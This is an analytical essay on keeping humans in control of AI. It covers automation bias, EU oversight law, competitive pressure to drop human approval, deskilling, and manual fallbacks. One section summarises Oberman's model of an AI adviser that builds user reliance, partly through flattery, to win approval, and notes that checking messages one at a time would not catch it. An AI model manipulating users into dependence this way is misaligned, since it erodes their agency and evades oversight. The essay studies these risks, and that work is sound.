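Davidson thinks a few dozen people would probably stay in charge, and Kulveit thinks perhaps nobody would. This disagreement matters less for most people than it seems to, because neither view offers much reassurance to anyone outside that group. An aligned AI gives someone control only if it is aligned to them or to an institution they can influence.

### How well people catch machines' mistakes

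An AI that nearly always does what people want will sometimes be wrong, and someone has to notice when it is. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether people do, using 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. The professionals were as likely to follow an ordinary system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. The fair system reduced bias by gender but not by nationality, so the improvement came from changing the AI rather than from having a person oversee it.

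The professionals may have had no good way to see the problem, because someone who looks at one applicant at a time cannot easily tell a biased rejection from a close call. A supervisor with figures for a thousand applicants could see the bias more easily, which suggests that some oversight works better on many decisions together than on each one alone.

Doctors also make errors by trusting a machine's output too readily, a tendency called *automation bias*. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans, both with and without AI. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI. That figure does not show that they would have done better without AI, since it leaves out the errors that the AI prevented.

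The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled material with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they had a favourable opinion of AI. Designers can address the first problem by making suggestions as easy to reject as to accept.

People do not always defer to a machine's recommendations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2018 study of judges in Kentucky, who at first adjusted their decisions to the recommendations of a tool that assessed defendants' risk, then gradually returned to their earlier practice. The judges kept control of their decisions, whether or not they decided well.

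A more accurate machine is harder to oversee usefully. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions and gets 10 wrong. A reviewer catches half of the mistakes, but she also overturns 2% of the 990 correct decisions. She puts 5 right and spoils about 20, which leaves 25 wrong decisions instead of 10. Her review reduces the number of mistakes only if

e > f / (c + f)

where e is the AI's error rate, c the fraction of its errors that she catches, and f the fraction of its correct decisions that she overturns. With c at 0.5 and f at 0.02, the AI has to be wrong more than about 3.8% of the time. If it were wrong 10% of the time, she would cut the errors from 100 to 68.

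A manager who counts mistakes will therefore tell her to stop checking once the machine is good enough. This may be a bad decision, because the count treats every mistake alike, and one of the five she caught might have ruined the company. The count also leaves out the value of her being able to say no.

### The EU's rule on human oversight

The European Union legally requires that people be able to oversee certain AI systems. Article 14 of its AI Act covers *high-risk* systems, which include those used in hiring, education, credit and policing. Under the text given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, "remain aware" of automation bias, and halt the system safely with a stop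 button or similar means. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* notes that the article requires only that a person be able to override the system, not that anyone be present.

Article 14 deals in some detail with two of the four conditions of control, information and means. The safe halt only partly provides a workable alternative, since it prevents a crash but does not replace whatever the system was providing. The article sets no minimum time for a decision, so an arrangement that gave a clerk a clear screen, a stop button and nine seconds per case might satisfy most of its wording.

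The strictest provision covers systems that identify people from a distance, for instance by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have each verified it. If each of them missed 40% of false matches, and their mistakes were independent, both would miss 16%. But both might misread the same blurred photograph, so the true figure would probably be between 16% and 40%. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could do the most harm.

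It will be hard to tell whether anyone complies with requirements for human oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that there is no clear standard for when oversight is effective or when an overseer has recognised her own automation bias. An overseer who knows she has this bias may also still be influenced by it.

The rule does not apply yet. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. One reason was that the technical standards were late. The bodies writing them missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard, on quality management, by October 2026,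 according to the updated timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says they only gave Brussels more time.

### Approval at the speed of machines

Suppose a company's purchasing software places an order every ten seconds and a person needs five minutes to check one. The company would need thirty people checking at once to keep up. A single checker could review about 3% of the orders, or approve all of them after spending ten seconds on each. If she approved them all, her signature would be on every order, but like the manager who approved equipment for data centres, she would have formal authority over all the purchases and real authority over very few.

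Competition can remove even the requirement for human approval. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) retells "the Production Web", a story the AI researcher Andrew Critch published in 2021. A steel company's software requests prices from hundreds of suppliers. Most have sales staff who take hours or days to reply, but a few have software that replies in seconds. Because delay costs money, the steel company's software soon learns to buy only from the fast suppliers. Automated firms begin to deal mainly with each other. When an executive insists on approving large deals, her competitors close theirs in minutes and her shareholders revolt. Countries that require human approval lose the firms to countries that do not. By the time people want to stop the process, the same machines run their food and water supplies.

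Nobody in the story wants to remove people from control, but competition might lead them to do it. For example, two suppliers can each avoid £1 million of bad orders a year by having a person check orders. If only one of them does this, it still avoids the bad orders but loses £3 million to its faster rival.

| | Rival checks | Rival does not check |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplier checks** | +£1m | −£2m |
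| **Supplier does not check** | +£3m | 0 |

The supplier earns more by not checking, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both stop checking, and each earns nothing instead of the £1 million it could have had. A law requiring both to check would leave both better off, provided neither could move abroad to escape it.

AI companies describe their situation in much the same way. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that executives and researchers see a race they cannot safely slow on their own, and want governments and rivals to impose restraint on everyone. They have commercial reasons to welcome rules that also bind their competitors, but anyone in the suppliers' position would ask for such rules too.

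The story exaggerates the value of speed. A company buying £10 million of ore would wait a day for a price 2% lower, which would save it £200,000. Speed matters most where prices change by the second, as on stock exchanges, and people have kept some control even there. If the main American share index falls 7% in a day, the exchanges normally halt all trading for fifteen minutes, as they did four times in March 2020. The rule gives people time to think without requiring them to judge each trade. It works because an economy can manage without a stock market for fifteen minutes, but a halt in the electricity supply would be much more disruptive.

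### Policy myopia

Governments may also let their ability to make decisions decay. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how this could happen when AI systems choose what officials and voters see. *Policy myopia* is the habit of attending to visible crises while neglecting larger, less visible problems.

Sahoo's argument has three stages. First, AI systems that compete for attention make short, emotional issues look more urgent than they are, and governments move money towards those issues. Second, institutions that plan ahead lose their staff. For example, an economist who could forecast a banking collapse leaves because she keeps having to stop and deal with that week's emergency. As human judgement gets slower and worse, handing decisions to AI looks more sensible, and doing so weakens human judgement further. Third, the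 machines keep applying the values people originally gave them, and nobody has the expertise to revise those values. Elections continue and representatives approve budgets, but the systems that draft the recommendations make the real choices.

In a simulation, human capacity fell past the point of no return in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as formal ways to contest decisions. Sahoo concludes that these safeguards delay the outcome without preventing it.

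These numbers come from equations, not from the history of any government. The theory includes a threshold below which rebuilding human expertise is no longer worthwhile, so it comes close to assuming that the loss is permanent. The mechanism is more believable than the dates, because governments do neglect prevention, and a ministry that had not made a difficult decision for twenty years would probably make one badly. But some governments have resisted this neglect. The Netherlands pays for flood defences from a separate Delta Fund, so that ministers are less tempted to spend the money on something else after a dry decade. Sahoo proposes similarly protected budgets for institutions that work on prevention, and the Dutch example suggests that voters will accept the cost if they remember a flood.

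### Control as a job

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to stay in charge because control will become a large part of their work. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to the machines of the industrial revolution. Those machines took over most physical work, and many workers moved to operating and supervising them. Narayanan and Kapoor think that mental work will change in a similar way, and that more and more jobs will consist of telling AI systems what to do, monitoring them and limiting what they can access.

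They argue that people can oversee a system without approving its every action. Engineers can use automatic cut-outs, audits, and restrictions that give a program access only to what its task requires. Companies have reasons to use these methods, because an AI that nobody controls makes too many costly mistakes. This is a good answer to the example of the clerk with nine seconds per case. The exchanges' trading halt is one such control, as were the rules Jarred Sumner gave the agents that rewrote Bun.

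Sumner's example also shows a limit to their forecast. He spent his time much as they predict, on specifying and supervising, but he did alone what would otherwise have taken a team. Controlling these systems may remain human work but employ few people, and those who lose their jobs gain no control when someone like Sumner keeps his.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread slowly, over decades, and do not think machines will soon be able to outmanoeuvre the organisations that use them. In November 2025 they published a joint list of views with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI able to do everything people can would not be a normal technology if it came soon, and that AIs should not yet make important decisions or control critical systems. So the forecast that people will supervise AI depends on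 AI still benefiting from supervision. If companies keep human controllers because the systems make expensive mistakes without them, those systems still need people. The arithmetic of the reviewer suggests that a company might stop keeping them once the mistakes became rare.

### The dispute of November 2026

Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. According to Mills, they reason that once an AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to do so becomes irrational or even unethical.

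Mills connected this view with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he had told an interviewer that people would want to hand "life-critical" decisions to AI. He had also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

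Rivals had already objected in public, without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, called the expectation of a handover "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles" and added that not everyone who expects a handover thinks it would be good.

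Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He compared the question to the old argument about autocracy, where faster decisions would not justify giving up self-government. Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

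Amodei's main complaint was that the Axios report confused AI that governs society with AI that completes a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing a program. He called the first "a terrible idea", according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. Altman had also called a handover a "terrible idea" earlier that month. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes Amodei as saying that more freedom for the second kind of AI is "clearly desirable in many cases" and will save lives. He accused rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" for repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, agreed with his criticism of the slogans.

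The distinction is useful. A passenger in a driverless car has given up steering but still chooses where to go, just as the owner of a thermostat chooses the temperature. If Amodei's earlier remark about life-critical cases referred only to tasks like these, it is consistent with his reply.

But an AI can end up governing by doing many small tasks. If it decides every application for a disability benefit, and nobody else understands how it weighs the evidence, it has in effect set the country's policy on disability. Parliament could still change the law, but it would first have to find out what the policy was. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro also quotes, fears that within twenty years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore". If that happened, people could keep all their rights to govern but be unable to use them.

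Davidson takes a third position, that it could be "a grave mistake" not to hand over control to an AI if there were strong evidence that it was aligned. His reason is that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent. One reply is Amodei's comparison with autocracy, which implies that legitimacy matters even when the machine would decide better. A practical reply is that people who handed over control because the evidence was good would need some way to take it back if the evidence turned out to be wrong.

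Amodei's distinction is hardest to apply when the task is to build the next AI. Whoever does that work helps to determine what later systems will aim at, so an AI that did it alone would also influence how machines behave towards everyone. Amodei accepts that this work may need limits and that people should supervise it. The Straits Times reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September. People may still choose what that code is for, but the percentage does not measure how much of that choice they have kept.

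## What losing a function does to a person's agency

The engineers who no longer write that code have lost a function, regardless of who controls the systems they work on. This loss may affect their *agency*, the capacity to form aims and bring about results through one's own choices. To have agency, a person needs their own aims, the skill to pursue them, and circumstances in which the results depend on their choices.

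A person can lose one part of agency and keep the others. A pianist who breaks her wrist loses her skill but still wants to play. A prisoner may have skills and plans, but the door stays shut whatever he decides. Someone who buys whatever her phone recommends gets what she chooses, though the aim may be the advertiser's.

Losing a function can damage one part of a person's agency and leave the rest intact. On the day a ship got satellite navigation, its navigator could still work out a position from the stars and still wanted to bring the ship home, but the course no longer depended on her measurements. Her skill would fade only later, if she stopped practising. The captain still chose the port, so the change did not reduce the captain's agency.

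### Operators who only watch

A faded skill causes trouble when someone suddenly needs it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in process industries such as chemicals, where designers had automated normal running but kept an operator to watch the controls and take over in an emergency. The designers often thought people unreliable, yet they left the operator every task they did not know how to automate.

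An experienced operator can change a plant's output smoothly with few adjustments, while a novice overcorrects and makes it swing to either side of the target. Because physical skills deteriorate without use, an operator who has spent years watching a plant run automatically may control it no better than a novice. She may also not know what state the plant is in. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what was happening, but an emergency leaves no time for this. Since she takes over only when something is wrong, she also needs more skill than usual.

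Suppose a plant has 200 disturbances a year and four operators, so each deals with 50. If automation handles 98% of them, each operator deals with one a year, and it will be one that the automation could not handle.

Watching is difficult too. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. An operator also cannot check a computer's decisions as it makes them if her employer installed it because it decides faster and better than she does.

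Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on simulators, though nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. The most reliable plants might need to spend the most on training, because they offer the fewest real faults to learn from. She also passed on a worry that the next generation of operators would lack the experience of the first, who had once run the plants by hand.

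Some operators evidently minded losing the work. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch it to manual control.

### Doctors with and without AI

The best-known measurement of skill loss from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021 and used it only on certain days. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the system arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined on days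 without AI.

Adjusting for the patients' age and sex barely changed the result. But the study was observational, and Poland suspended its screening programme at the same time, on 1 January 2022. This let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may miss more adenomas, and the new patients may have had fewer to find.

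The colonoscopies with AI give some support to these explanations, because heavier workloads or healthier patients would lower detection both with and without AI. Doctors using AI found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% without it a few months earlier. In a separate trial, the same device had raised detection by about a fifth, which would have taken 28.4% to about 34%. Budzyń and colleagues favour another explanation, that using AI makes doctors worse without it and that trials comparing doctors with and without AI therefore exaggerate its benefits. The doctors also found as many advanced adenomas per patient as before.

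Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
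| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly worse afterwards. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a margin of error from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figure of 0.69 falls below that range, so a lasting loss of that size looks unlikely in Norway. However, the experienced Norwegians did no better while using the AI. They may have largely ignored it, and so not come to depend on it.

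Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had given it up. The effect in Poland may therefore have been a temporary lapse of attention rather than a loss of skill. Even a temporary lapse could harm a patient whose doctor's AI failed that morning, which is the situation Bainbridge had in mind. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study.

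Three months is also a short time in which to forget anything. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study in which Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues looked at accountants who had used an automated system that didn't use AI for more than a decade. By the time the accountants lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

### Skills that people never learn

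Experiments give better evidence about learning because researchers decide who gets the AI. In a trial at Anthropic, 52 software engineers did a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, according to Scientific American, the engineers who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI users did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to supervise an AI.

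*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews several larger trials. In one, about a thousand secondary-school students practised mathematics. Those with access to GPT-4 did 48% better than those without it on the practice problems, but 17% worse in an exam they took without it. A third group, who used a version that gave hints instead of answers, did 127% better in practice and not detectably worse in the exam. In another trial, with 211 people, those who had used an assistant scored higher when tested without it than those who had not used one, and most of the gain lasted at least a week. The gain was largest among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts.

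Having AI may also make people less willing to try. In a reading test with 168 people, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that those who had just lost access to AI solved 76% of the last three problems, compared with 89% for people who had never had it. Those who had lost access also skipped more of these problems.

The results may be mixed because people learn from the thinking they do themselves. In an experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people's later performance was more closely related to how much reasoning they had kept doing themselves than to how often they had asked for help. But people who like reasoning may also be better at puzzles. Fan notes that the trials controlled only what kind of help participants got, not how much thinking they did, and that no study yet justifies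 a claim about the whole population.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a programming contest site from 2018 to 2025. Signs of reliance on AI were associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those who also took part in elite contests that ban AI. Those contests may select people who learn well anyway. Knowing they would have to compete without AI may also have given these users a reason to keep practising.

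### Capability erosion

A firm can lose skills even if none of its staff forgets anything. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, describes how this could happen in software. AI produces work that looks good, and managers mistakenly conclude that it has replaced the ability behind the work, which Rohde calls *capability masking*. They then hire fewer people and rely more on outside AI suppliers. *Capability erosion* follows as unwritten knowledge disappears, the remaining staff spend more time checking, and beginners have fewer chances to learn. If many firms do the same, the economy becomes more fragile and a few suppliers gain power over it.

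The problem is easy to miss because its effects are delayed. Suppose a programmer needs ten years' experience to lead a project, and a firm hires no beginners from 2026 to 2030. The firm saves their salaries at once and still gets its usual supply of new project leaders until 2035, but it gets none from 2036 to 2040.

Rohde combines other people's findings and offers no new data. Some of the evidence is already old for this field, including a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI while believing it had made them faster. Rohde also accepts that AI can help well-run teams that keep human review. The main uncertainty is whether firms will need the lost skills again. If AI can lead projects by 2036, losing those skills will not harm firms, but the people they never hired will still have missed their chance to learn.

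### An adviser that one is free to ignore

A person can also lose power over results while her aims and skills stay the same. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, gives the example of someone who asks an AI for driving directions. It is usually right, so she stops checking, and a year later she follows it turn by turn. Oberman models this with a number, ε, for the share of her behaviour that follows the advice. After each message,

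new ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

where η is how strongly the message builds reliance, for instance by flattering her, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If η is 0.1 and δ is zero, her reliance goes from 0 to 0.10 after one message and 0.19 after two.

Suppose that each day she can do either a difficult task that she values at 1 or an easy one that she values at 0. Without advice, she would always choose the difficult task. If her reliance on an adviser is 0.19 and the adviser always recommends the easy task, her expected value falls from 1 to 0.81 a day.

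Oberman's index of disempowerment compares what she could have achieved before she had the adviser with what she can expect now, judged by her original aims. It is the harm the adviser has already done to her situation, plus what she can no longer guarantee, minus a credit for any help. Here the index is 0.19 a day. If the adviser always recommended the difficult task, she would get the full 1, and the credit would reduce the index to zero. But she could still guarantee only 0.81, because the adviser might change its recommendation. A person can therefore do as well as ever and still have less power to ensure a good result regardless of what the adviser recommends.

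An adviser might make users rely on it without wanting power. Oberman assumes that its reward is the user's approval, and that people who rely on it approve more readily. Building reliance lowers approval slightly at first and raises it more later, so the adviser benefits only if the relationship lasts long enough. In one example, the conversation must last at least 16 messages. With no limit on length, the adviser would keep building reliance for 64 messages, until the user followed its advice about 47% of the time. Inspecting messages one at a time would not prevent this, because each could look harmless. A firm limit on reliance would restrict how much the user could lose from then on, and regularly wiping the adviser's memory could remove the incentive, but neither would undo earlier harm.

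The model's least realistic assumption is that people follow advice automatically. A driver whose directions lead into a lake will usually brake, and will trust the directions less afterwards. The loss is therefore most believable where people can't tell good advice from bad. Oberman also leaves out people who use advice to make better plans of their own, and the decay of unaided skill, which would make the loss worse.

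### When people want less

Oberman also holds the person's aims fixed in the model and leaves changes in them for future work. There is older evidence that aims can shrink when people lose a function. In 1931 and 1932, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed and left most families without work. The villagers had far more time to read, and the library had stopped charging for loans, yet borrowing had fallen by about half in two years. Political clubs also lost members.

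Poverty may explain much of this. The families with the most money were also the most likely to keep making plans. Marienthal shows that unemployed people can lose interest in things they are free to do, but it doesn't show that this would happen if they had a comfortable income.

### Anders and Promethean shame

Günther Anders thought people could lose confidence in themselves even while still working. In his 1956 book on human obsolescence, he described taking a friend to a technology exhibition in 1942. The friend fell silent before the machines and hid his hands behind his back, as if ashamed of such clumsy instruments. Anders called this *Promethean shame*, after the Titan in Greek myth who stole fire for humanity.

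Most people have had no part in making any particular machine and meet it as something to buy, so they have little reason to be proud of it as a human achievement. Anders, quoted in Desperado Philosophy's *Promethean Shame* (2026), writes that a product is more likely to be "proof of one's own insufficiency" than of one's power. Engineers can redesign a machine and replace its parts, while people are stuck with the bodies they were born with. Anders thought people had become ashamed of having been born rather than made.

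People can feel this kind of shame without losing a function. The chapter *Günther Anders* explains that Anders imagined all machines merging into one "mega-machine", in which every person and part serves the needs of the whole. People could be ashamed of how badly they performed in it even though it still needed them.

A friend's gesture is weak evidence for a claim about a whole era, and *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology* notes that Anders deliberately used exaggeration as a method. Few people feel ashamed next to a crane, but the feeling may be stronger when a machine does something they are proud of doing. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* describes a software engineer who dreads hearing his colleagues ask, "Why don't you just give it to Claude?" He feels replaceable and minds that his colleagues no longer see him as an authority, though he doesn't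 mind that Claude solves the problem in a few minutes. If what he feels is shame, he feels it before other people rather than before the machine.

### Danaher on effort and outcome

When a machine solves an engineer's problem, he still has his skill and his aims, but the solution no longer depends on his effort. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher considers this the most serious danger of automation. He argues that much of what makes a life meaningful is contributing to something valuable outside oneself, such as curing a disease or discovering a truth. If machines do these things better, people still benefit, but only as recipients. If a machine cures a medical researcher's disease, she benefits as much as any other patient and may be delighted, but the cure is not her achievement.

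Danaher's argument is strongest where only the outcome matters. It would be wrong to make patients wait for a cure so that a researcher could find it herself. The argument is weaker where people also value how something comes about. A mother who bakes her son's birthday cake isn't needed to supply one, since the shop sells better cakes, but this cake exists because of her effort.

An outcome can depend on a person's choices without depending on her effort. For example, a homeowner can choose how warm her house is by setting the thermostat, without doing the work of heating it. This is why control matters so much to people without a function. If they could still decide what the machines did, their choices would affect outcomes even though their effort no longer did. If they had lost control too, neither their choices nor their effort would affect outcomes outside their private lives.

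Danaher's answer is that people could find much of what they need in games, including sports and invented worlds. People still play chess although computers have beaten the best of them since 1997. A computer can find a better move, but it can't win a player's match for her, because the rules require her to win it herself. Games therefore preserve skill, aims and results that depend on effort. This is enough only if people can be satisfied with results that matter mainly because they have agreed to care about them. Many sports fans evidently are, but a doctor who gave up medicine for chess might feel that she had lost something.

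### Release from necessary work

Danaher nevertheless welcomes the end of paid work. He argues that most jobs are bad for the people who do them, and he is clearly right in one respect, since a job takes up much of a person's life with somebody else's aims. A cleaner with a talent for painting may not have time to paint. If machines did the cleaning and she kept her income, she could choose how to spend more of her day, so losing her function would increase her agency.

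Many retirees and people of independent means live without paid work. Charles Darwin lived on family money, which let him spend eight years studying barnacles. Lotteries provide more systematic evidence because they distribute money at random among players. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) found that winning a large prize made Swedes more satisfied with their lives, even many years later. However, winners do not usually give up work altogether, so these results are better evidence about the freedom to work less than about having no function at all.

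Retirees have usually spent decades gaining skills and friends at work. A retired carpenter can make furniture for pleasure because she learned to make it for a living. Somebody who had never expected to be useful would have to learn carpentry for its own sake, as many people learn music, and that takes persistence. A bored retiree can also often find work or volunteer, because other people still need help. If machines met all those needs better than she could, she would lose that option.

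Darwin also had an important unsolved problem to work on, which a whole population might lack. In June 1858 Alfred Russel Wallace sent him an essay containing the theory of natural selection, which Darwin had been working on for twenty years. Darwin wrote to a friend that all his originality would be "smashed". He recovered and published *On the Origin of Species* the next year, and he still had plenty left to discover. If a machine could answer a naturalist's every question by the evening, she could still enjoy studying barnacles, but she would always face the loss of originality that Darwin feared when Wallace's essay arrived.

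Part of the harm of losing a job comes from being without one while other people work. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014) found that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, although they had no job before or after. This is probably because people expect the unemployed to work but do not expect it of pensioners. If nobody had a job, the shame of being without one might disappear. An aristocrat's pride in not having to work would presumably disappear too, since it relies on other people having to.

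People who are useless to every machine system may still need each other. A father who teaches his daughter to swim achieves something by his own effort, and she may want to learn from him even if a machine would teach her faster. Friendship and family give people many such functions, and gains in efficiency alone do not take them away. But people could lose these functions too if they came to prefer the company of machines.

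## Whether people should be kept necessary on purpose

If being needed protects people, governments and firms could reserve some tasks for humans even where machines do them better. Whether this is worth doing depends on the purpose of the rule. A country might require an official to start each new power station in person, or a hospital might have its surgeons operate without robots one day a month.

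One aim of keeping people necessary is *leverage*, which people have if they can threaten to withhold something. Another is a *fallback*, so that people can take over when machines fail. The third is to preserve *skills*, because somebody may want them later or because having them is good for the person. A single rule rarely serves all three aims. An official whose key starts a power station has some leverage, but turning a key takes no skill, and she couldn't run the station if its software failed. A crew that can run it by hand is a good fallback but has very little leverage while the software works. A retired engineer who drives a steam engine at weekends preserves a skill but doesn't protect anybody else.

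### How to reserve work for people

Firms can keep manual operation in working order, which means paying for switches, spare parts and crews that are idle most of the time. They can also build in a step that only a person may complete. In the ceremony that unlocks the internet's root key, for example, the equipment does nothing until enough officers are present.

Regular practice without automation is a cheaper way to maintain people's skills. In 2013 the FAA urged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often. The US Navy stopped training officers to navigate by the stars, then resumed in the 2010s, partly because an enemy could jam satellite signals. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) want something similar for people who supervise AI agents. They argue that today's agents weaken the skills supervisors need, and that developers should treat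 supervisors' needs as at least as important as the agents' abilities.

Workers can also reserve functions for people by collective agreement. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days in October 2024, partly over automation, and won a contract that forbids fully automated terminals. They won it while a strike could still close the ports. The contract expires in 2030, and they will then have to negotiate the ban again.

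### Ukraine's power grid, December 2015

On 23 December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. They had been inside the companies' networks for more than six months. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, attributes the attack to the Russian state in *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) describes staff watching helplessly as the hackers moved the cursors on their screens and shut down one substation after another.

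The hackers also tried to stop anyone from turning the power back on. They wiped computers and flooded a call centre with thousands of calls. According to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), they also overwrote the software in the devices that carry commands to the substations. After that, dispatchers could not close circuit breakers remotely, even from a working computer.

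After the attack on Ukraine's power grid, the electricity companies sent field staff to the substations to switch the equipment from automatic to manual and close the breakers by hand. Everyone had power again within three to six hours, according to SANS's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*. One company, Kyivoblenergo, lost 30 substations at about 3:30 p.m. and had reconnected all 80,000 affected customers by 6:56 p.m. The worst-hit companies then ran their systems by hand for months because they could not trust their networks.

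Restoring power by hand worked because the breakers had manual controls and the companies still employed enough people who could use them. If each substation takes a crew an hour, including the drive, ten crews can restore 30 substations in three hours, while two crews would need fifteen. SANS warned that utilities more reliant on automation might not be able to restore much of their system manually. Two US senators proposed a study of replacing some automated grid controls with manual procedures, so that an attacker would have to physically touch the equipment (Security Today, 2019).

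It was a fairly easy test, however, because the outage affected a small fraction of Ukraine's customers and the weather was unusually mild for December. After another attack in 2016, staff again closed breakers by hand, this time without a full view of the system, which put the equipment at risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Attacks on Ukraine's Electric Grid* (2024) lists manual control as only one reason the cyberattacks did so little damage, along with the attackers' mistakes, foreign help and some luck. Missiles did far more harm, and manual control is little help once a transformer has been destroyed. Between 10 October and the end of 2022, the average Ukrainian household spent a total of five weeks without electricity.

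Nothing suggests that the crews gained any say over how the companies were run, even in the months when the worst-hit ones relied on manual operation. Their work is a good reason to keep a manual fallback, but it doesn't show that being needed gives people leverage.

Several governments now ask for this kind of fallback. Cybersecurity Dive reported in May 2026 that CISA wanted operators of vital services to prepare to run without other networks "for weeks to months", and to practise switching to manual operation. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), joint guidance with CISA and others, recommends disconnecting all vital systems in the same test, because testing only one may miss a shared dependency, such as a clock or a login service. It also recommends keeping a paper copy of the plan. The Congressional Research Service adds that exercises often start with everything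 in working order, whereas Ukraine's engineers have had to run a grid that was already damaged. CISA had earlier advised companies to assume in their plans that the control system itself is working against them, which means the fallback can't depend on that system.

### A protocol for deciding what not to automate

Most firms decide whether to automate a job by comparing costs. Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, propose a protocol that makes firms count other losses too. The three work at an AI laboratory at the bank Santander, but the protocol is not official bank policy. An analyst scores a role from 0 to 1 on four risks of automating it: losing unwritten knowledge, losing resilience, having to bring people back if regulators demand it, and losing the trust of customers and staff. The role then goes through five gates in order and stops at the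 first one it fails.

| Gate | To pass | If the role fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Net benefit | At least 15% | Keep the person |
| 2. Unwritten knowledge | Risk below 0.70 | Keep the person |
| 3. Resilience | Risk below 0.70 | Keep the person |
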